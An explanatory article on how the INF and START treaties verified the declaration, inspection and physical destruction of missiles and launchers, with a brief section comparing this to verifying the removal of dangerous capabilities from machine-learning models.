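# How the INF and START treaties had missiles and bombers destroyed, and whether AI capabilities could be removed as verifiably

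## The treaties and what had to be proved

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of their missiles. Under the treaty, in September 1988, American technicians at an army ammunition plant in eastern Texas strapped down the rocket motor of a Pershing missile, burned out its propellant and crushed the empty casing while Soviet inspectors watched.

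Each government had to convince a justifiably suspicious rival that a real weapon was gone and would not come back, without revealing how the weapon worked. The INF Treaty and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, specified detailed physical procedures for this, including what to burn, where to cut, how deep to dig, and how long to leave the pieces outdoors. The treaties call this process elimination, and an item that has gone through it no longer counts under the treaty. Conversion alters an item so that it can no longer do the task the treaty limits but leaves it otherwise usable.

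### What each treaty covered

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It covered all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). The ban applied to both nuclear and conventional missiles but not to those on ships and aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes. The two countries had to eliminate missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres within 18 months and the rest within three years, along with their launchers and the equipment and buildings specific to them. Neither side could produce or flight-test such missiles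 once the treaty was in force, or possess any after the destruction was complete. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

For much of the six years of talks, the Soviet side wanted a looser treaty that would exempt missiles outside Europe or restrict them more lightly. The Americans held out for a worldwide ban because the missiles were mobile. The SS-20, the three-warhead Soviet missile whose deployment from 1977 had started the dispute, travelled by road, so missiles moved east could be moved west again. Neither side was much inclined to take the other's word. The Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks in November 1983 and stayed away for more than a year.

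START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, covered the weapons that could reach the other country's homeland: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It required each side to come down to no more than 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, and 1,600 launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A ceiling like this is harder to check than a ban. Under the INF Treaty's ban, a single working SS-20 seen anywhere after 1991 would have been evidence of a violation. Under START I, large numbers of weapons legally stayed in service, so an inspector who saw a missile learned little until someone compared it with the declared count.

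| Treaty | Signed | In force | End | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Lapsed 2 August 2019 | Ban on ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | Expired 5 December 2009 | Ceilings on long-range missiles, launchers, bombers and the warheads attributed to them |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | Never | None | Further cuts, with a ban on multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles |
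| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | Expired 5 February 2026 | Lower ceilings on the same kinds of weapon as START I |

START II never entered into force, so any procedure that appears only in its text was never carried out. The United States accused Russia of deploying a new cruise missile within the range banned by the INF Treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later.

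New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The Arms Control Association explains that the third limit prevented either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could use to "break out", meaning to expand past the limits before the other side could respond.

### What the treaties counted

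For treaty purposes, a nuclear missile is several objects. The warhead is the part that explodes. The delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it. The launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile takes off. A bomber needs no launcher, but New START counted it in both categories. An accountable item is any object that a treaty counts or requires a state to eliminate.

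The elimination procedures cover delivery vehicles and launchers, and both states kept the nuclear devices that came off them. This was largely because silos are big and immovable, which makes them easier to count than warheads that fit in a storeroom. START I therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so that a count of launchers gave an upper limit on the warheads a side could have ready for use. When a state eliminated a silo, the warheads assigned to its missile were no longer counted, wherever they physically went. The limit was therefore reliable only if the silo was truly unusable.

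New START instead counted what was actually on each missile. Inspectors could pick one missile on short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The host country could cover them to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. Like this one, all the procedures were designed to let inspectors confirm one fact without revealing the rest.

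### Satellites, inspectors and museums

The treaties relied on two methods of verification, national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* also counts intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a flight test, as part of national technical means. In an on-site inspection, the other side's people observe and take measurements at the site.

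Satellite monitoring works far better when the monitored state cooperates. Under the INF Treaty, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring and accepted strict limits on concealment. During the elimination period, the Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of certain garages at short notice, up to six times a year. These garages housed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and opening the roofs helped American satellites check that no SS-20s were at those bases.

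The two countries agreed to more inspection than they ever had before. The White House listed separate visits to check the initial declarations, watch eliminations and confirm that a site had closed, as well as short-notice visits and a permanent presence at the gates of one missile plant in each country. It stressed that the short-notice visits were designed to protect forces and intelligence facilities outside the treaty. Five NATO members also had to sign a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors to the bases where American missiles stood.

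The last years of New START give some idea of what inspectors add. The two countries stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, the US State Department detected no Russian breakout from the central limits in those years, but in three consecutive reports it could not confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. In its 2024 report, the department judged that Russia was probably close to that limit for much of the year and may have been slightly over it for part of the time. The Federation of American Scientists attributes that judgement to national technical means alone. Satellites could therefore rule out a large build-up but left some doubt about how many warheads the missiles carried. Elimination is easier to verify by satellite,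 because a blown-up silo or a bomber in pieces is large and can be left in place until a satellite passes over.

In the treaties, "static display" means permanent exhibition, as when a museum puts a disabled missile on a plinth. The White House message therefore lists it alongside launching and accidental loss, apart from burning, crushing and the other methods of destruction. A separate term, "display period", refers to the time for which remains must lie in the open for satellites to photograph.

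### Where things stand in December 2026

None of these treaties is in force, and for the first time since 1972 no treaty caps the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally responded, while Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Donald Trump rejected the offer. The two sides reached no agreement on the proposal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February that Russia's policy was to stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but no inspections verify this.

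The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Washington and Moscow still carry out risk-reduction measures from the Cold War. Both still run nuclear risk reduction centres, which they once used to notify each other of INF eliminations.

The United States has begun to look at undoing some of its own conversions. To comply with New START, it had disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. An act of July 2025 provided $62 million for conversion work on the tubes after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects that reopening them would take several months, if not years, and would meet significant internal opposition. How hard it is to bring an item back into use depends on the time and money required and on the opposition to doing so.

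The most recent diplomacy has changed little. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump held an unprecedented three-way summit in Shenzhen, China. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985, and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way reduction treaty, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and was not binding.

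The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) likewise finds no steps towards limits in the declaration, but notes one possibly hopeful sign. In his own statement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control. This is weak evidence of a change in policy. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* reports that Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the next day that as far as he understood China's position had not changed, and that he saw no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way talks soon. Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports that a week after the summit the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the three governments had no separate consultations on nuclear risk planned so far, though their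 diplomats could arrange further steps themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. One of its analysts co-wrote a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which states would use national or commercial remote sensing to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. If states can agree to nothing stronger, the parts of the INF and START procedures that relied on satellites seem the most likely to be reused, and those that needed inspectors to take measurements on site will have to wait.

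### The same question about a machine-learning model

A machine-learning model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. During training, a computer runs through a great deal of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Nobody writes in a particular capability by hand, and usually nobody can identify the weights that hold it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data, to change how it behaves. Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove certain knowledge or a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. People ask whether outsiders could verify such a removal as they once verified the destruction of missiles, since the parties would be in much the same position. A company or government would claim that its model could no longer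 do something dangerous, and a regulator or rival state would want proof. The owner would be reluctant to hand over the weights for examination, because anyone who has them has the model. Governments have so far spoken of limits on AI mostly in general terms. The Korea Times reported that, after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. The restoration cost also has a counterpart here, the relearning cost, which is the data and computation needed to train the capability back in.

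## Declaring, counting and identifying the weapons before destruction

The Soviet inspectors who watched a Pershing motor burn in Texas could be sure that one motor was gone, but they could not tell from the fire how many others the United States had. If the motor had been a dummy, they would have learned nothing. The two countries therefore had to agree on a total before the destruction began, and the inspectors had to satisfy themselves before each elimination that the object in front of them was one of the weapons counted.

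### The declared inventory

In a memorandum attached to the INF Treaty, each country declared its missiles, launchers and support equipment, site by site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the memorandum gave each site's latitude and longitude to the second, with a diagram of the area open to inspection and photographs of each type of missile. It also gave the length, diameter and weight of each stage (a section of the rocket with its own motor) and the weight of the canister, the tube that holds the missile. An inspector could check a real missile against these figures with a tape measure and a scale.

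In the June 1988 version of the declarations, the United States listed 2,332 items at 31 sites, including 846 missiles and 289 launchers. The Soviet Union listed 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers. These figures differed slightly from those in the first exchange, which gave the position on 1 November 1987. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that the first exchange covered 2,619 missiles, 73 fewer than the two countries eventually destroyed. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reprints an American list of Soviet lapses, including data errors that Moscow corrected in the summer of 1988.

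From then on, the two sides had to keep the memorandum up to date. Each had to report an elimination within 48 hours and update all its data every six months. When a side moved missiles between sites, it had to finish the move within 25 days and report it within 48 hours of finishing. Inspectors could therefore choose a site and compare what they found there with the latest data reported for it.

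### Sixty days of baseline inspections

Each side checked the other's list between 1 July and 29 August 1988, in what the treaty called baseline inspections. Roland Lajoie, the American general in charge of the On-Site Inspection Agency, recalls in *The INF Treaty* that his teams averaged two inspections a day in those months. The United States had set up the agency in January 1988, and nobody had much experience of such work. Harahan notes in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe had produced only five inspections in its first year, whereas the INF Treaty allowed more than 340.

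The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July. After the required wait of at least four hours, its leader named the site he wanted to see, an SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia. The Soviet side then had nine hours to get the team there. Within one hour of the announcement, it also had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the base, which left little time to hide anything. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the base commander at Rechitsa showed the inspectors a diagram with the exact number and location of the treaty items. They spent about eight of their permitted 24 hours inspecting the site, and then the leaders of both teams signed a report in English and Russian.

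Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, inspectors could examine any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. If the host said a container held a banned missile, they could only look at the outside and measure it to make sure it was too small to hold two. If the host said a container of that size was free of banned missiles, they could generally weigh it or look inside. The host had little reason to falsely declare a missile, because each one it declared added to the number it would have to destroy.

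After measuring the canisters from the outside, the Americans still had to rely on Soviet figures for the SS-20 itself. The Soviets at first said their crews never took the missile out of its climate-controlled canister because it became too unstable. They eventually agreed to what Lajoie called "an impressively intrusive procedure", in which Soviet crews removed an SS-20 and separated its two stages, and the Americans measured and weighed each stage with their own devices.

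### From notice to signed report

A country that wanted to start eliminating missiles had to give 30 days' notice and say where the missiles were coming from. The other side had to announce its inspectors at least 72 hours before they arrived. It could send up to 20, twice as many as for a baseline inspection. When they arrived, the inspectors received a schedule of the eliminations, which they compared with the earlier notice.

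The host's incentives were reversed at this point, because a government that passed off a dummy as an SS-20 could keep a real one. The inspectors could therefore no longer take the host's word for what was in a canister. In August 1988, Lajoie led a team to the Kapustin Yar test range for the first elimination of a Soviet missile under the treaty. The Soviet crew had opened both ends of the canister so that the Americans could take measurements and confirm the missile's type.

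Both governments had to accept the measurements, although neither trusted the other's instruments. Inspectors could bring tape measures, portable scales, radiation detectors and cameras, but their hosts examined everything at the point of entry. The equipment stayed there in a store that neither side could open alone. At most inspections only the hosts could use the cameras. They took the pictures the inspectors asked for, on instant film that produced two prints, one for each side. An inspector and an escort signed each measurement as soon as they had it. Both governments therefore received the same evidence, which made it hard to argue later about what the inspectors had seen.

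The inspectors had to hand over a written report in both languages within two hours of finishing. It listed what they had counted and measured, along with any ambiguity the hosts could not clear up, and the hosts could add comments. The inspectors could remind their escorts of the agreed procedure if they saw a departure from it, but as Richter points out, neither team could rule on whether a country had complied with the treaty, a decision left to their governments.

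This system caught small discrepancies. The American list that Hafemeister reprints includes two SS-12 missiles found at a base after they should have left it, SS-20s parked briefly outside the boundaries of two elimination sites, and nearly 200 prohibited trips by missiles on their launchers, which the Soviet side had itself reported. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributes these lapses mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considers none of them militarily significant. That seems right, and it is fairly reassuring that the accounting was detailed enough to pick up two misplaced missiles out of 1,846.

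### Watching the factory gates

A count of existing missiles soon goes out of date if a factory is making new ones. The permanent teams at the factory gates were there to detect new production. Each team could have up to 30 inspectors and keep watch around the clock for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-12s, SS-20s and SS-23s. The Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Both teams patrolled the perimeter and checked what came out, but could not enter the plant.

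Magna was simpler to monitor because the United States was not assembling any permitted missile that looked like a banned one. The Soviet inspectors only had to check whether anything leaving was large enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the thresholds were 1.02 metres in diameter and 3.68 metres in length, and the two sides later reduced the length to 3.25 metres. The inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported four Soviet television cameras at Magna and 28 American ones at Votkinsk.

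The Americans needed more equipment because Votkinsk was still making the permitted SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, and they worried that the plant might send out an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the SS-25 had a first stage much like the SS-20's and left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railcar. The clearest differences were that the SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and that its second stage was a slightly different size. Lajoie said that the second stages were within six inches of being identical, while the Federation gives their lengths as 3.07 and 2.87 metres, a difference of about eight inches. Lajoie did not think a hidden SS-20 very likely at the one place in the Soviet Union where 30 Americans were permanently stationed, but he wanted to be able to rule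 it out.

Sensors in the ground set off an alarm whenever a vehicle left, and an infrared profiler recorded its outline for comparison with the dimensions of an SS-20. The inspectors then stopped each missile railcar, measured it, went inside and measured the canister. The two canisters were so alike that the inspectors could not tell from these measurements which missile was inside. So eight times a year, the Americans could choose a missile and have the front of its canister removed so that they could look in.

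Random openings like these are much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a single missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year, ten of them disguised SS-20s. Eight random openings would find at least one about two times in three, but if only one missile were disguised, they would miss it nine times in ten. Even with the canister open, the inspectors had trouble seeing past the third stage of an SS-25 to measure the second.

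The American solution was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar to pass through. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, and the Americans intended to scan every missile that left the plant. Installation took until January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the way the machine stored images on magnetic tape, to its operating procedures and to its radiation safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and Soviet officials would not let the Americans scan it. By agreement, the car went into a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for more than a week.

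On 9 March, according to the Federation of American Scientists, plant officials announced that they were taking the missile car away and that others would follow without X-rays. The Americans protested, photographed the car and had the canister opened. Two more missile cars left that day after a manual inspection. James Baker, the US secretary of state, complained to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they agreed on changes to the procedures after five days, and the X-ray machine was running by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

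The Soviet side had some reason to worry, because the missiles in the railcars were legal, modern weapons on their way to units that would probably aim them at the United States. Lajoie said that the Americans were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty on shorter-range missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), Moscow wanted to be sure that the machine photographed only as much of the missile as was needed to measure it. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors had no lookalike to rule out and could manage with a rod and a tape, which suggests that the cost and intrusiveness of identification depend largely on how closely a permitted item resembles a banned one.

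The resemblance also caused difficulties at missile bases, because the Soviet Union could turn an old SS-20 base into an SS-25 base. Inspectors used radiation detectors on short-notice visits to such bases, since an SS-20 with its three warheads gives off a different pattern of neutrons from an SS-25 with one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* adds that they could check inside one SS-25 canister on the site.

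### Serial numbers on mobile missiles

Because START I limited weapons rather than banning them, its inspectors had to tell a declared SS-25 from one built in secret, which they could not do by measuring the missiles. During the negotiations, the Los Angeles Times described a plan to tag weapons so that inspectors could later distinguish legal ones from clandestine production.

START I adopted a simple form of tagging. Each missile for a mobile launcher had to carry a unique identifier, a production number that the owner applied with its own technology and was not allowed to reuse. The owner declared the numbers, and inspectors could read them on site and check them against the declared list. This made the ceiling easier to verify, because a missile without a listed number was evidence of a violation wherever it was found. An owner could still put the same number on two missiles, but it would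 be caught if inspectors found both.

Otherwise, START I kept much of the INF routine on a larger scale. The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required 72 hours' notice before inspectors arrived for an elimination and 16 hours before they arrived to check declared data, the same as under the INF Treaty. It let each side list up to 400 inspectors and another 300 people to monitor factories. Hafemeister attributes START I's 280-page length to the procedural problems the two countries had with the INF Treaty.

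### The undeclared SS-23s

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit only declared sites and look only for the systems the treaty covered. Lajoie stressed that they could not go wherever and whenever they wanted. If an owner left a missile off the list and kept it at an undeclared site, the inspectors had no way to find it.

In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, Soviet-made missiles with a range of about 500 kilometres. The United States had not known that East Germany had any, and it then learned that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Hafemeister quotes a Senate committee report that puts the total at 72 missiles, none of which the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviet Union had destroyed all 239 of the SS-23s it did declare, by the agreed procedure and in front of American inspectors. Nearly a quarter of the 311 SS-23s now known to have existed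 were therefore never part of the process. American teams had inspected Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but the treaty gave them no access to the bases of those countries' own armies.

Moscow replied that it had done nothing wrong, because it had transferred the missiles before the treaty applied and the three countries were not parties to it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Soviets held that they had no duty to destroy, or even report, weapons they no longer controlled. Washington thought this account was probably accurate but was not satisfied with it. The sources differ on whether the Soviets claimed to have transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed in December 1987 or only before it entered into force six months later.

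In September 1991 the American government found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It said that Moscow had understandings with the three countries that amounted to "an undisclosed program of cooperation". It was more tentative about an actual breach, finding only that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the rules on elimination by failing to destroy, in the agreed way, the re-entry vehicles associated with those missiles.

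The charge of bad faith rested partly on a comparison with West Germany, which owned American-made Pershing 1a missiles. During the negotiations Moscow had insisted that these be eliminated, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised to scrap them, although West Germany was not a party to the treaty either. This made it hard for Soviet negotiators to argue that they had not thought about allies' missiles. But according to the Senate report, the United States never asked about such arrangements, partly because it did not want to discuss the Pershings.

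In *The SS-23 Issue*, the Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990) argued that the late discovery exposed weaknesses in American monitoring, and that on-site inspection would make up for only a small part of the information the United States was losing. His argument is hard to dispute for undeclared weapons, since the United States learned of the missiles from an East German announcement. The military consequences were probably small. Richter notes that in peacetime Soviet forces kept all the nuclear warheads for their allies' missiles, so the three countries could not have launched a nuclear attack with them on their own. The American government still judged that, on balance, the treaty had strengthened Western security.

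The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reported that Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had fewer than ten SS-23 missiles, which observers believed still worked. Both countries cited expense, the environment and their own security as reasons for not destroying them, though the United States had offered to help. According to Richter, the allied countries on both sides that owned shorter-range missiles destroyed them voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without verification under the INF Treaty.

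## Burning, exploding and launching the missiles

Once inspectors had confirmed a missile's type, its owner had to destroy it by the method the INF Treaty's elimination protocol set for that type. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 1987) aimed to let the other side reliably determine the type and number of items and to prevent anyone from restoring them for a banned purpose. Each country could choose its own equipment, and the two could agree on a different procedure if it achieved the same result.

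### A method for each kind of missile

About three-quarters of the 2,692 missiles ran on solid fuel, which is built into the motor casing at the factory. The owner had to burn or blow up each stage of these missiles. Burning uses up the fuel but can leave the casing and exhaust nozzle intact, and a factory might be able to refill an empty casing. The owner therefore also had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up whatever survived the fire. Soviet crews could blow up an SS-20 inside its canister, which destroyed both.

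The SS-4 and SS-5 were older Soviet missiles that ran on liquid fuel. Soviet crews had to cut off the engine nozzles and cut every propellant tank and the instrument compartment into two roughly equal pieces, because they could have refilled a missile whose tanks were only drained. They could not remove the nozzles at an assembly joint, where the factory had joined two parts and could rejoin them. Requiring roughly equal pieces also prevented crews from slicing a thin ring off the end of a tank and declaring the tank destroyed.

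A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft. The owner had to cut its body in two lengthwise and sever the wings and tail, again away from the assembly joints. A lengthwise cut runs through every section of the body, whereas a single crosswise cut might leave most of them whole. According to Lajoie, the US Air Force drained the fuel and sawed up missiles and canisters around the clock at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, usually over one weekend. Soviet inspectors flew in, watched for 48 hours and went home. The Federation of American Scientists records 17 of these visits for the base's 443 missiles, or about 26 missiles per visit.

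For nearly every type, the owner also had to crush or flatten the front section, which carries the warhead, after removing the nuclear device and guidance elements. Training missiles had to be destroyed too. They cannot fly, but crews can practise on them, and a country without missiles has little legitimate need for trained crews. The rules for training missiles were looser, and the owner could crush, flatten, halve or blow them up without inspectors present. The other side then had the right to inspect the remains.

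### A Pershing motor at Longhorn

In the last days of May 1988, before the INF treaty took effect, the US Army burned one Pershing motor to test a demolition site. An Army spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Motor Burned to Test Demolition Site* that any firing after 1 June would have counted as an elimination, which required 30 days' notice and Soviet witnesses.

The first official burn took place on 8 September at the Longhorn plant in eastern Texas. Twelve Soviet inspectors examined two missile stages, and technicians bolted each stage to a platform of concrete and steel. The inspectors then withdrew to a concrete bunker about 250 metres away. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles* reported that the first motor shook the ground for 58 seconds and the smaller second motor burned out in about 30. The inspectors could examine both motors before and after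 the firing.

The empty casings still had to be crushed. *A Breakthrough in Arms Control* (Farenthold, 1988) describes the Soviet and American teams walking behind one casing as a vehicle towed it to a hydraulic compactor, looking "for all the world like a funeral procession". The compactor flattened the casing, and Vice President George Bush, who was running for president, took two small pieces as souvenirs. The Army usually buried the remains on its own land.

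Sources disagree about which missile stages were burned that day. The On-Site Inspection Agency's history, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists both stages as coming from Pershing IAs, the older model. The Los Angeles Times reported one Pershing II and one Pershing I, and Digital Commonwealth's catalogue entry for a film of the event also lists one of each. The newspaper and the catalogue entry are probably right.

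Engineers ordinarily fire rocket motors on stands like these to find out how they perform, and the Army had 403 Pershing missiles to burn in less than three years. With gauges on the motors, it could have learned much about how solid fuel ages and applied the results to missiles that the treaty allowed. The protocol therefore banned data-collecting instruments on any stage that a country eliminated by burning. An inspector had to confirm that there were none and then keep the stage in sight until the fire was out, which also prevented anyone from swapping the stage for another after the inspectors had identified it.

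### Three SS-20s at Kapustin Yar

The Soviet Union blew up most of its solid-fuel missiles. It destroyed the SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia and the shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s at Saryozek in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times describes the July 1988 explosion of an SS-20 at Kapustin Yar as a test, while the Federation of American Scientists dates the first elimination there to 22 July.

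The explosion that Lajoie's team attended in August destroyed three SS-20s. After the inspectors had measured them, the missiles lay in a remote part of the range with their ends cut off and explosives packed around them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Destroy 3 SS-20s With Huge Explosion* put the charge at nearly a ton, and NZPA-Reuter's *SS-20 missiles blown up* put it at 625 kilograms of dynamite. The missiles' own fuel added to the blast. Ten American inspectors watched from six kilometres away and told reporters that the crew had handled the explosion properly. They then had to walk the site to confirm that nothing was left, although Lajoie thought the result was unambiguous even from a distance.

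Exploding a missile is quick and very hard to reverse, but it leaves nothing to count. A crushed Pershing casing can still be identified as one casing, whereas nobody could tell from a crater whether two missiles or three had exploded. At Saryozek, a single blast destroyed four SS-12s and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carlucci Tells Soviets They Talk of Defense but Arm for Offense*, left a crater about 20 metres wide. The count therefore depended on the record inspectors made immediately before the destruction began.

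Soviet officers planned to repeat the Kapustin Yar explosion twice a month for three years. At three missiles per explosion, that would have destroyed only 216 of the 582 SS-20s left after the launches, so later explosions must have been larger or more frequent. On 12 May 1991, the day of the last explosion, the crew crushed two front sections, with their instrument compartments and re-entry vehicles, and blew up the final two missiles at about four in the afternoon.

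### How many, and when

The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that the two countries destroyed every missile they had declared. The agency's history gives cumulative totals for each treaty year, which began on 1 June.

| Missile | Main method | By end of year 1 | By end of year 2 | By end of year 3 | Last destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Explosion, with 72 launched | 192 | 454 | 654 | 12 May 1991 |
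| SS-4 | Cutting | 149 | 149 | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | Cutting | 1 | 6 | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise) | Cutting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 5 October 1988 |
| SS-12 | Explosion | 600 | 718 | 718 | July 1989 |
| SS-23 | Explosion | 0 | 239 | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
| **Soviet total** | | | | **1,846** | |
| Pershing II | Burning | 34 | 106 | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| BGM-109G (cruise) | Sawing | 130 | 220 | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
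| Pershing IA | Burning | 169 | 169 | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| **American total** | | | | **846** | |

Two of the first-year figures are doubtful. The history lists all the SS-4s and Pershing IAs as eliminated in the first year, but dates the last elimination of each type to the second. This does not affect the final totals.

The Soviet Union had to move faster at first, because more than half of its missiles were shorter-range types with an 18-month deadline. The United States left 351 of its 846 missiles to the final year. This was partly because the treaty required each side to withdraw its longer-range missiles by whole operational units, so American eliminations came in bursts.

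The treaty also guarded against one side falling far behind the other in the last months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules*, by the 29th month neither side could keep more deployed longer-range launchers than it needed for missiles carrying a total of 171 warheads. Each Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads, so for the Soviet Union that meant 57 missiles.

### Seventy-two launches

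During the first six months, the treaty let each country destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. Soviet crews launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, in the east of the country, and American inspectors observed every launch.

The treaty banned flight tests, but launching a missile to destroy it is physically the same as testing it. The protocol therefore set conditions on such launches. It did not explain the conditions, but their purposes are fairly easy to infer.

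Every stage had to ignite, so that a crew couldn't fly a missile on its first stage with a dummy on top and keep the real second stage. The owner had to leave at least six hours between launches, which prevented it from rehearsing a wartime mass launch and gave inspectors time to confirm each missile's type by eye. The missiles had to fly from a declared elimination site to an impact area already in use for that type. Neither side could use the missiles as targets for interceptors, since 100 real missiles in flight would have been very useful for developing missile defences.

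As with the burning of stages, the owner could not collect data, either by receiving signals from the missile or by recovering recordings afterwards. There was an exception for range safety, the tracking that lets controllers react if a missile strays off course. Those signals had to be unencrypted, presumably so that the other side could check that the missile was transmitting nothing else.

No rule could stop the Soviet Union from learning from the launches that its missiles worked. All 72 launched on time, and the crews never needed the standby missiles. If those 72 were a fair sample of the force, the result suggests that at least 96 per cent of SS-20s would have launched successfully. They may not have been, because the crews had months of notice and an American audience, which gave them good reason to choose and prepare their missiles carefully. In any case, the Americans saw the same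 result, and neither country's plans included the missile.

The United States did not use the option, which Lajoie attributed to "the costs and complexities involved". It seems to have fired some of its missiles earlier, though. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (July 1988) cited a US government report that the two countries had already used up about 40 missiles, including 19 Pershing IIs, mainly by launching them on test ranges with dummy warheads. The article is unclear about the dates, but the inspection agency's history has no American launches under the treaty, so the Pershings probably flew before 1 June, while flight tests were still legal and the Army could collect any data it wanted.

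### START I's rules for mobile missiles

START I's detailed procedure for destroying missiles applied only to missiles for mobile launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, an American commentary, explains that other missiles counted towards a numerical limit only if they were deployed. To dispose of a spare silo missile, a country only had to make it inoperable and notify the other side. A spare mobile missile is more worrying because it can be launched from a vehicle, which is easier to hide than a silo.

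START I let the owner do much more of the work before inspectors arrived than the INF Treaty did. Under the INF Treaty, the owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements in advance. Under START I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, the owner had to remove the re-entry vehicles and could also remove the guidance electronics, the propellant, and the decoys and other aids for getting past defences. It could also take the missile out of its canister and separate the stages. Inspectors then confirmed the missile's type, read its unique identifier and watched the rest of the elimination.

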